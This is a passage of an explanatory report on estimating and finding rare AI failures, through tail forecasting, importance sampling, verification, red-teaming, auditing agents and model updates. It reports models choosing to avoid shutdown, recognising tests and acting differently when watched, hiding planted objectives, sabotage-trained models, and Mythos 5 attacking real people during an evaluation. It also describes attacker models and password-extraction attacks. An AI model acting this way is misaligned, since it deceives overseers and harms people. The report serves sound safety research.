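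2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. They rank the scores. The i-th highest of m scores gets the value S = i/(m + 1), an estimate of the share of all inputs that score higher.
4. They fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. They extend the line to the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign in front of b.) The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

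Suppose the worst of 100 questions makes the chatbot promise a refund with a probability of 0.000001, and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of 0.0001. Using just these two points, the line has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5:

| Number of questions | −log p for the worst question | p for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
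| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log p by 1.5. The shop has probably never seen a false promise, but it should expect a million questions to include one that produces a false promise about one in every 15 times it is asked.

The shop may also care about the total risk, which can be high even if no single question is likely to cause a failure. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false promise, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total, by drawing a probability for each future input from the test scores and the extended line.

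The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel pattern, is roughly a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel pattern here, but a particular model's scores might not follow it.

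They tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using requests the models were supposed to refuse. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast misuse among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

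Some of the misses were very large, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose an undesirable option, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no tested instruction had made the undesirable option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

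In all these experiments, the test inputs and the later inputs came from the same source, and the later inputs outnumbered the test inputs by at most 1,000 to one. A forecast covers only a failure that someone has already named, and it applies only until the developer updates the model.

### When a rare kind of input is missing

The line can be badly wrong if the worst later inputs differ in kind from the worst tested ones. Suppose one customer in 5,000 mixes two languages in a message, and the chatbot is far more likely to make a false promise in reply. A test with 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such message, while 100,000 later messages will contain about 20. The ten highest test scores will then probably all come from ordinary messages, so a line through them won't account for the mixed-language ones.

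*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) distinguishes this error from two others. If the test is missing a kind of high-risk input, the forecast is too low. If the true scores follow a curve instead of a line, the forecast can be too high or too low, depending on which way the curve bends. The third error comes from which inputs happen to end up in the test. With the usual settings, it makes forecasts slightly too high on average, and it differs between models only in scale.

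They then tried the forecast on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The bad output was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Jones and colleagues found underestimates much less often, probably in part because their inputs were more alike. For each topic, one model wrote all the requests from a single instruction, whereas real users send many different kinds of message. The results on real messages are therefore a better guide to what a chatbot's developer should expect, although they cover only one collection of messages and one narrow failure.

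Fitting the line better may not help, because common inputs may contain little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, their program repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, which stands for the model's later use. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set and adjusts the model to reduce the forecasting error.

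A model could become more predictable in this way by becoming worse. In a trial without a safeguard, the squared forecast error dropped from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of failing rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk score.

The main experiment with language models was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. The team trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. About one prompt in 300 was an especially effective attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for either training to lower the risk or correcting the forecasts afterwards.

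The advantage did not appear in a second experiment, in which a program had to find its way through a grid with traps. There, training for predictability reduced the error by a factor of 14, and training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. On the toxic messages, the first attempt ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

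A model might also learn to do well on the risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. The team checked over 8,000 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, which revealed the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. But training needs a deployment-sized collection of inputs, and the team's new test inputs were all of the kinds used in training. The shop's chatbot could learn to handle mixed-language messages more predictably only if the training set contained some.

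### Testing unusual inputs more often

A developer who suspects where failures lie can test those inputs more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let r(x) be the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The real failure rate is then

rate = average of F(x) × r(x)/q(x) over the test inputs

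Suppose one loan applicant in 10,000 has income in a foreign currency, and the model fails on a tenth of these applicants and nobody else. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so 1,000 random tests would almost certainly find no failures. If the lender instead draws half of the 1,000 tests from this group, it will see about 50 failures. The lender then weights each failure by the group's share of real applicants divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weighted failures add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives an estimated failure rate of about one in 100,000.

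The estimate is correct on average as long as every failing input has some chance of being tested. But if the failures are in a group the lender seldom tests, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a program to search for inputs that produce a rare output. They fed small language models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to find the correct frequencies, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

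One version of their importance sampling uses gradients to measure how much each possible input token raises the target token's score, and draws helpful tokens more often. It treats each position in the string separately. The other version takes a random walk through whole strings, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that help only in combination. The first version did better on the smallest models and the second on larger ones, where combinations probably matter more.

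Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling on full answers from much larger chat models. For a fixed question, they estimated how often the model's random choices would lead to a bad answer. To get enough bad answers, they added a vector to the model's activations that made the behaviour more common. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write a certain answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

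They tried this on leading questions that might tempt a model to flatter the user or invent facts. With the same number of answers, importance sampling was always at least as accurate as ordinary sampling, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour. Across their experiments it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

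Their estimates also show how little a test of one wording may reveal. When another model reworded requests that should be refused, without trying to trick anyone, the probability of a bad answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues still forecast the worst case among unseen requests accurately by combining many such estimates. The forecasting task was fairly easy, because they divided 25 rewordings of each request at random between the test and the unseen set, so nearly every unseen request also appeared in the test in different words.

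Importance sampling on this scale requires access to the model's parameters and a judge that recognises bad answers. It also produces failures on purpose, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could be dangerous when the failures are severe. This is one reason they prefer to extrapolate.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling requires finding at least one failure, which is sometimes practically impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so that it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen hash. But treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash.

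Their logit decomposition applies a similar idea to a language model's activations. Logits are the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens. The program runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the last step. It splits each set of activations into the part that points in a direction favouring the target token and the remainder. It then pairs the first part from each run with the remainder from every run and counts how many pairs would produce the target token.

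Suppose the model outputs the target token whenever the two parts together contribute more than 10 points. In 1,000 runs, the highest contributions are 6 from the first part and 5 from the second, but they occur in different runs, and no run's total reaches 10. Pairing every first-part contribution with every second-part contribution gives a million pairs, including the 6 and the 5, which total 11. If that is the only pair above 10, the estimated probability of the target token is one in a million. With 65,000 runs, there are over four billion pairs.

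Logit decomposition is weakened by its assumption that the two parts vary independently. The parts are chosen to be uncorrelated, but they can still be related in other ways, such as both being extreme on the same inputs. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remain interested in it because training a model to lower such an estimate could reduce failures that no search can find.

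Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the pairing with multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into several likelier steps. An event with a probability of one in a million, for instance, can be six steps with a probability of one in ten each. Their program works as follows:

1. It fits a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and draws a large set of artificial activations from it.
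2. It scores each one by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest competing token.
3. It sets a threshold that only some of the activations reach, records the share that do, and discards the rest.
4. It copies the survivors to restore the original number, then moves the copies around at random without letting them drop below the threshold.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with higher thresholds until the target token wins, and multiplies the recorded shares.

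The comparison used the same models and target tokens that Wu and Hilton used. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer on average, but its errors varied more between tokens.

The best method depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu counted the two about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and about as well as logit decomposition on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had avoided the problem of zero estimates by adjusting each method's results to fit the known probabilities. A developer can't do this, because those probabilities are what they are trying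 to find.

These experiments are still far from a working safety test. The models had one, two or four layers, the inputs were random strings instead of real questions, and a "failure" was a single token. The reference answers for the rarest tokens are uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The artificial activations also may not match any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic estimates and "not certified bounds".

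### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that a model's output meets some condition for every input in a defined range, including inputs nobody has thought of. It does not rely on testing a sample of inputs.

Suppose a tiny network scores applicants by a number x between −1 and 1, which measures how far their income is from the average. It has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the lender wants proof that it is always above zero. A verification program first works out that each neuron lies between 0 and 1. This guarantees only that the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the claim. The program then considers two cases. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.5. If x is negative, h₁ is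 zero and the score is again at least 0.5. Together the two cases cover every possible x, which no number of tests could do.

Each additional neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors checked experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 such neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, although a good program can rule out most of them in large groups. They proved that several properties held for whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and found an input that violated another property.

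Verification tools have since handled much larger networks, mainly by calculating tighter ranges so that they need fewer splits. Since 2022, the tools' yearly competition has included questions about VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters. Nubank's network has more than twice as many parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has nearly 60 times as many. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much a tool has proved, because some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change. Proofs for language models have been narrower still. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and co-authors verified text classifiers with up to three layers against changes to one or two words.

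Most of these proofs cover small changes to a particular input. A proof that a photograph keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly does not apply to other photographs. Some useful conditions cover far more inputs. For example, a lender might try to prove that a higher income never lowers anyone's score if everything else stays the same, which would rule out that fault for every future applicant.

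A condition such as "the chatbot never misleads a customer" is much harder to write down. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a complicated failure by using another model to judge the output. That makes the condition precise, but a proof would then show only that the judge never labels an output a failure.

A proof can also be correct about a mathematical description of a network while the running program behaves differently. Littlewood and Strigini considered this gap more fundamental than mistakes in the proofs, which they expected better tools to reduce. For example, computers round numbers as they calculate, but some tools for verifying neural networks ignored the rounding. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this to construct images that a network misclassified, although a tool had proved that it would classify them correctly.

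## How can unknown kinds of failure be found before a model is used?

A shop that knows its chatbot might wrongly promise refunds can estimate how often this will happen. Developers also need to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. They can search in several ways, but each requires someone to decide something in advance, such as which inputs to try or what counts as a bad output.

### Models that tie on the usual test

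Many different rules can get almost the same score on an evaluation set from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of these rules. For example, the lender's job-only and debt-only rules get the same score when steady jobs and low debt go together. If debt-free freelancers start to apply, the job rule will refuse them and the debt rule will approve them.

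A fault in the training data can mislead every model trained on it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improved the score, so any accurate model trained on those photographs would probably use it. When a training procedure is underspecified, however, retraining with a different random seed can produce a model with a different fault, or with none. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in models for images, medical scans, text and health records. A developer can therefore sometimes get a better model without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, but needs a test that shows which model is better.

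They describe three kinds of stress test that can do this:

| Stress test | What the developer does | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compares accuracy between groups within the usual evaluation set | The variable that defines the groups, such as skin type |
| Shifted | Measures accuracy on inputs from a different source, or on altered inputs | How the new inputs should differ, such as coming from another camera |
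| Contrastive | Changes one input and compares the two outputs | The change, and how the output should respond to it |

All three depend on a guess about what might go wrong. A lender can avoid some of the guessing by retraining its model several times and examining the recent applications on which the versions disagree. This would probably pick out the freelancers, but only once some of them had applied, and it would miss a fault that all the versions share, like the ink marks.

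### Predicting which rule a model has learned

If tied models differ internally, a developer might be able to predict how one will treat unfamiliar inputs without having any. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on 270 very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each model read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered true or false. Two rules fitted all the training strings:

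- Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Under the nesting rule, it must also never have more closing than opening brackets at any point, reading from the left.

The counting rule and the nesting rule both label "(())" true and "(()" false. The rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. The training data contained no strings of that kind, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds it did contain. The team then tested the models on 1,000 strings of the missing kind. On these, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Changing only the random seed or the order of the training data could change a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

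Another 18 models classified the unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, which the team had not planned for. These models could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from an early stage of training.

To predict which rule a model would follow, the team looked at its attention heads. A head is a part of an attention layer that gives each earlier position a weight that sets how much information the head takes from it. In some models, a head's weights at the end of the string separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all the others. A model needs information about those positions to apply the nesting rule, but not to count brackets. The team flagged every model with a head that separated the positions this way on at least 80% of the relevant familiar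 strings.

None of the one-layer models had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of the flagged ones mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The flag caught 68% of the models that did so. Li and colleagues also checked whether their predictions worked for models left out of the analysis, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Basis for the prediction | Other models with the same training settings available | Training settings not seen before |
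|---|---|---|
| Flagged head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The team could make predictions from a model's settings alone if it had already seen other models built the same way. The attention patterns were useful when the settings were new, because the settings then predicted almost nothing.

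To test whether the patterns caused the behaviour, the team then made the heads give equal weight to every position. Accuracy by the nesting rule fell in models with a head that picked out the offending positions in unfamiliar strings, so that head had probably been helping. Accuracy rose in models with a head that picked out all the other positions, which means that this head had interfered with the nesting rule even though it was just as good a sign of it.

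A pattern can be a useful sign of a rule without being its cause, because the same training can produce both. Geneticists can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without assuming that the hair affects the painkiller. Li and colleagues suggest that the interfering head is either a side effect of learning about nesting or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Experiments on familiar strings would have revealed little of this, since the same change lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

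The team found a similar sign in 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while a model that moves the first auxiliary moves "doesn't". Of the models with a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, though disabling it had almost no effect.

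This would be hard to do with a large language model. The team could learn what the pattern meant only because it could check the behavior of many models, and a developer usually has one or a few. Individual attention heads also matter less in large models. Most importantly, the team already knew the two candidate rules, so it knew what kind of pattern to look for. It had discovered the first-bracket rule from the models' answers, not from their attention.

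*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that researchers could anticipate failures from a model's internals if their claims about those internals held up on new data. In the paper's example, a translation model is trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron in the model could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no sentence like those in the training data would show which. An explanation of a model can therefore be underspecified by the data, just as the model can.

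### Grouping a model's errors

Sometimes the evaluation set already contains examples of a serious failure, but the average score hides them. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and co-authors examined a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and only 0.77 for untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

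The researchers found this by labelling the drains themselves. Slice discovery programs look for such weak groups, or slices, without any labels for them:

1. The program runs the model on the evaluation set and records its errors.
2. A separate network turns each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists.
3. The program groups inputs that have similar lists and on which the model makes similar errors.
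4. It ranks the groups by error rate.
5. A person or a language model looks at the worst groups and describes what their members have in common.
6. The developer collects new inputs that fit the description and checks that the model fails on them too.

The developer doesn't have to name the weak group beforehand, but does have to supply the right answers, a minimum group size and a network whose lists reflect the difference that matters. For example, if a chest drain hardly affects the list, the program won't group patients with drains together.

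The last step guards against coincidences. Suppose a model is wrong 4% of the time and the program examines 1,000 random groups of 50 inputs. About 14 of these groups will have an error rate of 12% or more by chance, and someone may still find a plausible description for them.

Even the better programs miss many groups. In 2022 Sabri Eyuboglu and co-authors tested their program, Domino, on 1,235 known weak groups. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier programs. The next year, Nari Johnson and co-authors found in a study with 15 participants that such programs gave people some help in working out where an image model failed. None of these programs can find a group with no members in the evaluation set, such as the lender's freelancers.

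### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or programs write new inputs to try to make a model fail. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and co-authors at Anthropic released records of almost 39,000 attempts by paid participants to get harmful replies from language models. People can invent tactics that the developer never considered and notice unexpected kinds of bad replies. But they are slow, and they tend to try tactics that people like them would think of.

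In the same year, Ethan Perez and co-authors automated the search with a second language model as the attacker:

1. The attacker writes questions.
2. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answers them.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, decides whether each answer is offensive.
4. Further training makes the attacker more likely to write the kinds of question that worked.

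Without the last step, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them got an offensive answer. With that step, one version of the attacker got offensive answers over 40% of the time, but more than three quarters of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Training had rewarded the attacker for getting offensive answers, so it kept exploiting one weakness. Developers can also reward variety, but then they have to choose how to measure the difference between two questions.

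In automated red-teaming, a classifier has to recognise the bad output, so the developer must specify it more precisely than in human red-teaming. An offensiveness classifier, for example, would not flag a polite answer that contains a dangerous medical error. The attack's success rate is also a poor estimate of how often real users will encounter the failure, because they aren't trying to cause it.

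### Agents that audit other models

An AI agent can run a more open-ended search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method for turning activations into text, built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works as follows:

1. The agent receives instructions to find the root cause of a model's misbehaviour, and as many examples of it as possible.
2. It talks to the model and looks for odd replies.
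3. It forms a hypothesis and checks it with more questions or with other tools. Depending on the experiment, it can search the training data, look at the internal features of a sparse autoencoder or read descriptions of the activations.
4. It writes a report.
5. Another model compares the report with the right answer.

The agent doesn't need a list of suspected faults, but it does need some criterion for what counts as a fault. The last step is possible only if someone already knows the answer, so researchers plant a fault in a model and then test auditors on that model.

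In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a language model a hidden objective in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. The model also began acting on preferences from the list that this training had left out, so an auditor had to find the general objective of doing whatever reward models were supposed to like.

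Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth could talk to the model but had neither its parameters nor its training data. This comparison can't show whether the other teams succeeded because of the parameters or the data, but later experiments suggest it was the data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an earlier AI auditor succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text.

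The Anthropic team therefore gave its own auditor no training data and trained the auditor's tools only on general text. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the objective in 12–15% of runs when it could read text descriptions of the activations, and in under 3% when it could not, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions sometimes named the fictitious Oxford paper, but they did not help the auditor find more of the odd habits. When the team trained the method on a later layer of the network, the descriptions mentioned the habits but not the objective.

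Access to the right data was still very effective. An auditor that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. An auditor that could also search data from later stages did worse, because it expected to find the cause in the later data and spent most of its time searching there.

A 13% success rate can be useful if a developer can repeat the audit, because ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of finding the objective at least once. But eight or nine of the ten reports would probably be wrong, and outside an experiment the developer would have no known answer to check them against.

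Access to a model's internals looks less important in AuditBench, a larger test that Abhay Sheshadri and co-authors released in 2026. The test consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. Their AI auditor did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs, especially those in which another model wrote varied prompts. Some interpretability tools helped, but others that produced good evidence on their own did not make the auditor more successful. Behaviours planted through invented documents were easier to find than those planted through example conversations, so auditors may be less successful with other faults than with the Oxford model.

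An auditor in these tests can safely assume that something is wrong with the model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. With only five models, the result is also compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false alarm rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

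Faults that nobody planted provide more realistic evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, though almost nothing in the question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The method explained a failure that people had already noticed, which is easier than finding one that has not yet appeared.

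### When a model recognises the test

Any test of behaviour relies on the model acting the same way in use. Barez and colleagues warn that red-teaming is not a reliable defence against deceptive models, which might behave well only while being tested. To do this, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, and there is growing evidence that some models can.

In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. It chose not to, and in one such case its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check the descriptions for those tokens for signs that Opus recognised a test. They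 counted every response with at least one such sign.

| Where the responses came from | Share with signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Programming sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on Claude's website | Under 1% |

Both of the flagged programming sessions were about designing tests, so they were probably false alarms. The share exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. The percentages are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly the model expected a test. They would have been higher if the researchers had sampled 100 tokens instead of 50, and on the blackmail scenario the method found fewer cases than reading the model's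 text did. Comparisons between situations are more trustworthy, because the share rose when the researchers added activations associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted them.

Newer models seem much more likely to consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute described the test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

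If a model can recognise tests, they may greatly underestimate how often it causes harm. Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.74%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 96%, the measured rate will be 0.04%, or 25 times too low. There would then be a 67% chance that 1,000 tests would find no harm, in which case the developer would wrongly conclude that the true rate was below 0.3%.

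This is a worst case, since a model may suspect a test and still behave the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative.

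In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of its model Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether, or by how much, the audit made the model look safer than it is.

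Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Signs of recognition fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. But a test can't be perfectly realistic if the real situation would be dangerous.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend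 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its targets aren't real.

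## What changes when the model or its surroundings keep changing?

A test before release stays useful only while the model still behaves as it did when the developer tested it. Many models soon change. Lenders refit them to recent loans, developers fine-tune them, and chatbots store notes about their users. The people and prices a model makes predictions about also change.

### Retraining and expired advice

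Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant in March that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant finds a job that pays that much and reapplies in October, but the lender retrained its model in May and the threshold is now £46,000. The explanation is still correct about the March decision, but following it no longer gets the applicant a loan.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often counterfactual advice stops working after a model is retrained. They trained a model, generated counterfactuals to advise the people it refused, and then trained a second model of the same kind on newer or corrected data. On German credit data, the second model refused 4% of applicants who had followed the advice exactly when both models were weighted sums, 24% when they used gradient-boosted trees, and 37% when they were random forests, which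 average many trees. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, the figure ranged from under 1% to 100%. Counterfactuals could fail even when accuracy improved. On the bail records, the weighted sum's accuracy rose from 94% to 95.4%, while 98% of its counterfactuals stopped working.

Counterfactuals are fragile because a search for the smallest change stops just past the line between refusal and approval. Under simplifying assumptions, if retraining moves that line by δ against the applicants, then

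share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice clears the old line. If the advice clears an income threshold by £500 on average and the threshold rises by £500, about 63% of it fails. If it clears the threshold by £2,000 on average, only 22% fails, but applicants have to earn more to follow it.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared methods that build in such a margin. They tested the same counterfactuals against 200 altered versions of each model. Some versions had a different random seed, for example, and others had resampled data or a different number of layers. Even the most disruptive kind of alteration changed only 4.9% of predictions on average across four datasets. These were the results for applications for home-equity credit:

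| Method | Counterfactuals that still worked | Average change per variable, relative to its usual spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search, no margin | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS, which guards against small changes in parameters | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE, which checks advice against 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, which moves towards clearly approved cases | 100% | 0.96 |

APΔS appears to offer a good tradeoff here, but on breast cancer data only 11% of its counterfactuals survived retraining from a different random start, although 94% survived small changes in parameters. Its guarantee does not cover retraining.

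Some models update continuously instead of once a year. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, simulated this with three artificial data streams. On the worst stream, only 29–35% of the RobX advice still worked at the end, though on the mildest nearly all of it did. Their program checks each piece of advice after every ten new records. If the advice has failed or is close to failing, the program moves it a small step towards recent cases with the desired outcome, while pulling it back towards the applicant's original data. This kept 97–100% of the advice working on the worst stream. But revised advice does little to help an applicant who has spent six months following the old version. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, and accept the cost of approving applicants whom the new model would reject.

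### Better on average, worse on some cases

An update can also introduce errors in cases the old model got right, which researchers call negative flips. Suppose the old model classifies 80 of 100 applicants correctly and the new one classifies 85 correctly. The new model may have corrected 15 old mistakes and made 10 new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that cases near a model's dividing line are the most likely to flip, because a slight shift of the line can put them on the other side.

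In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct decisions that the new model also gets right. In the example, the score is 70/80, or 87.5%. They trained credit-risk models on 200 borrowers and then on 5,000. The AUC of a weighted sum rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 66%. The AUC of a small neural network rose from 0.70 to 0.80, and its score was 63%. Few lenders start with 200 borrowers, so ordinary updates probably get fewer previously correct decisions wrong.

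New errors do extra damage when people have learned where the old ones were. Bansal and colleagues had people play a game in which an AI assistant labelled objects as defective or not, and players could accept each label or pay to check it. Players learned where the assistant made mistakes, such as on blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players' scores improved if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors where the assistant had been right, they scored worse than players whose assistant was never updated.

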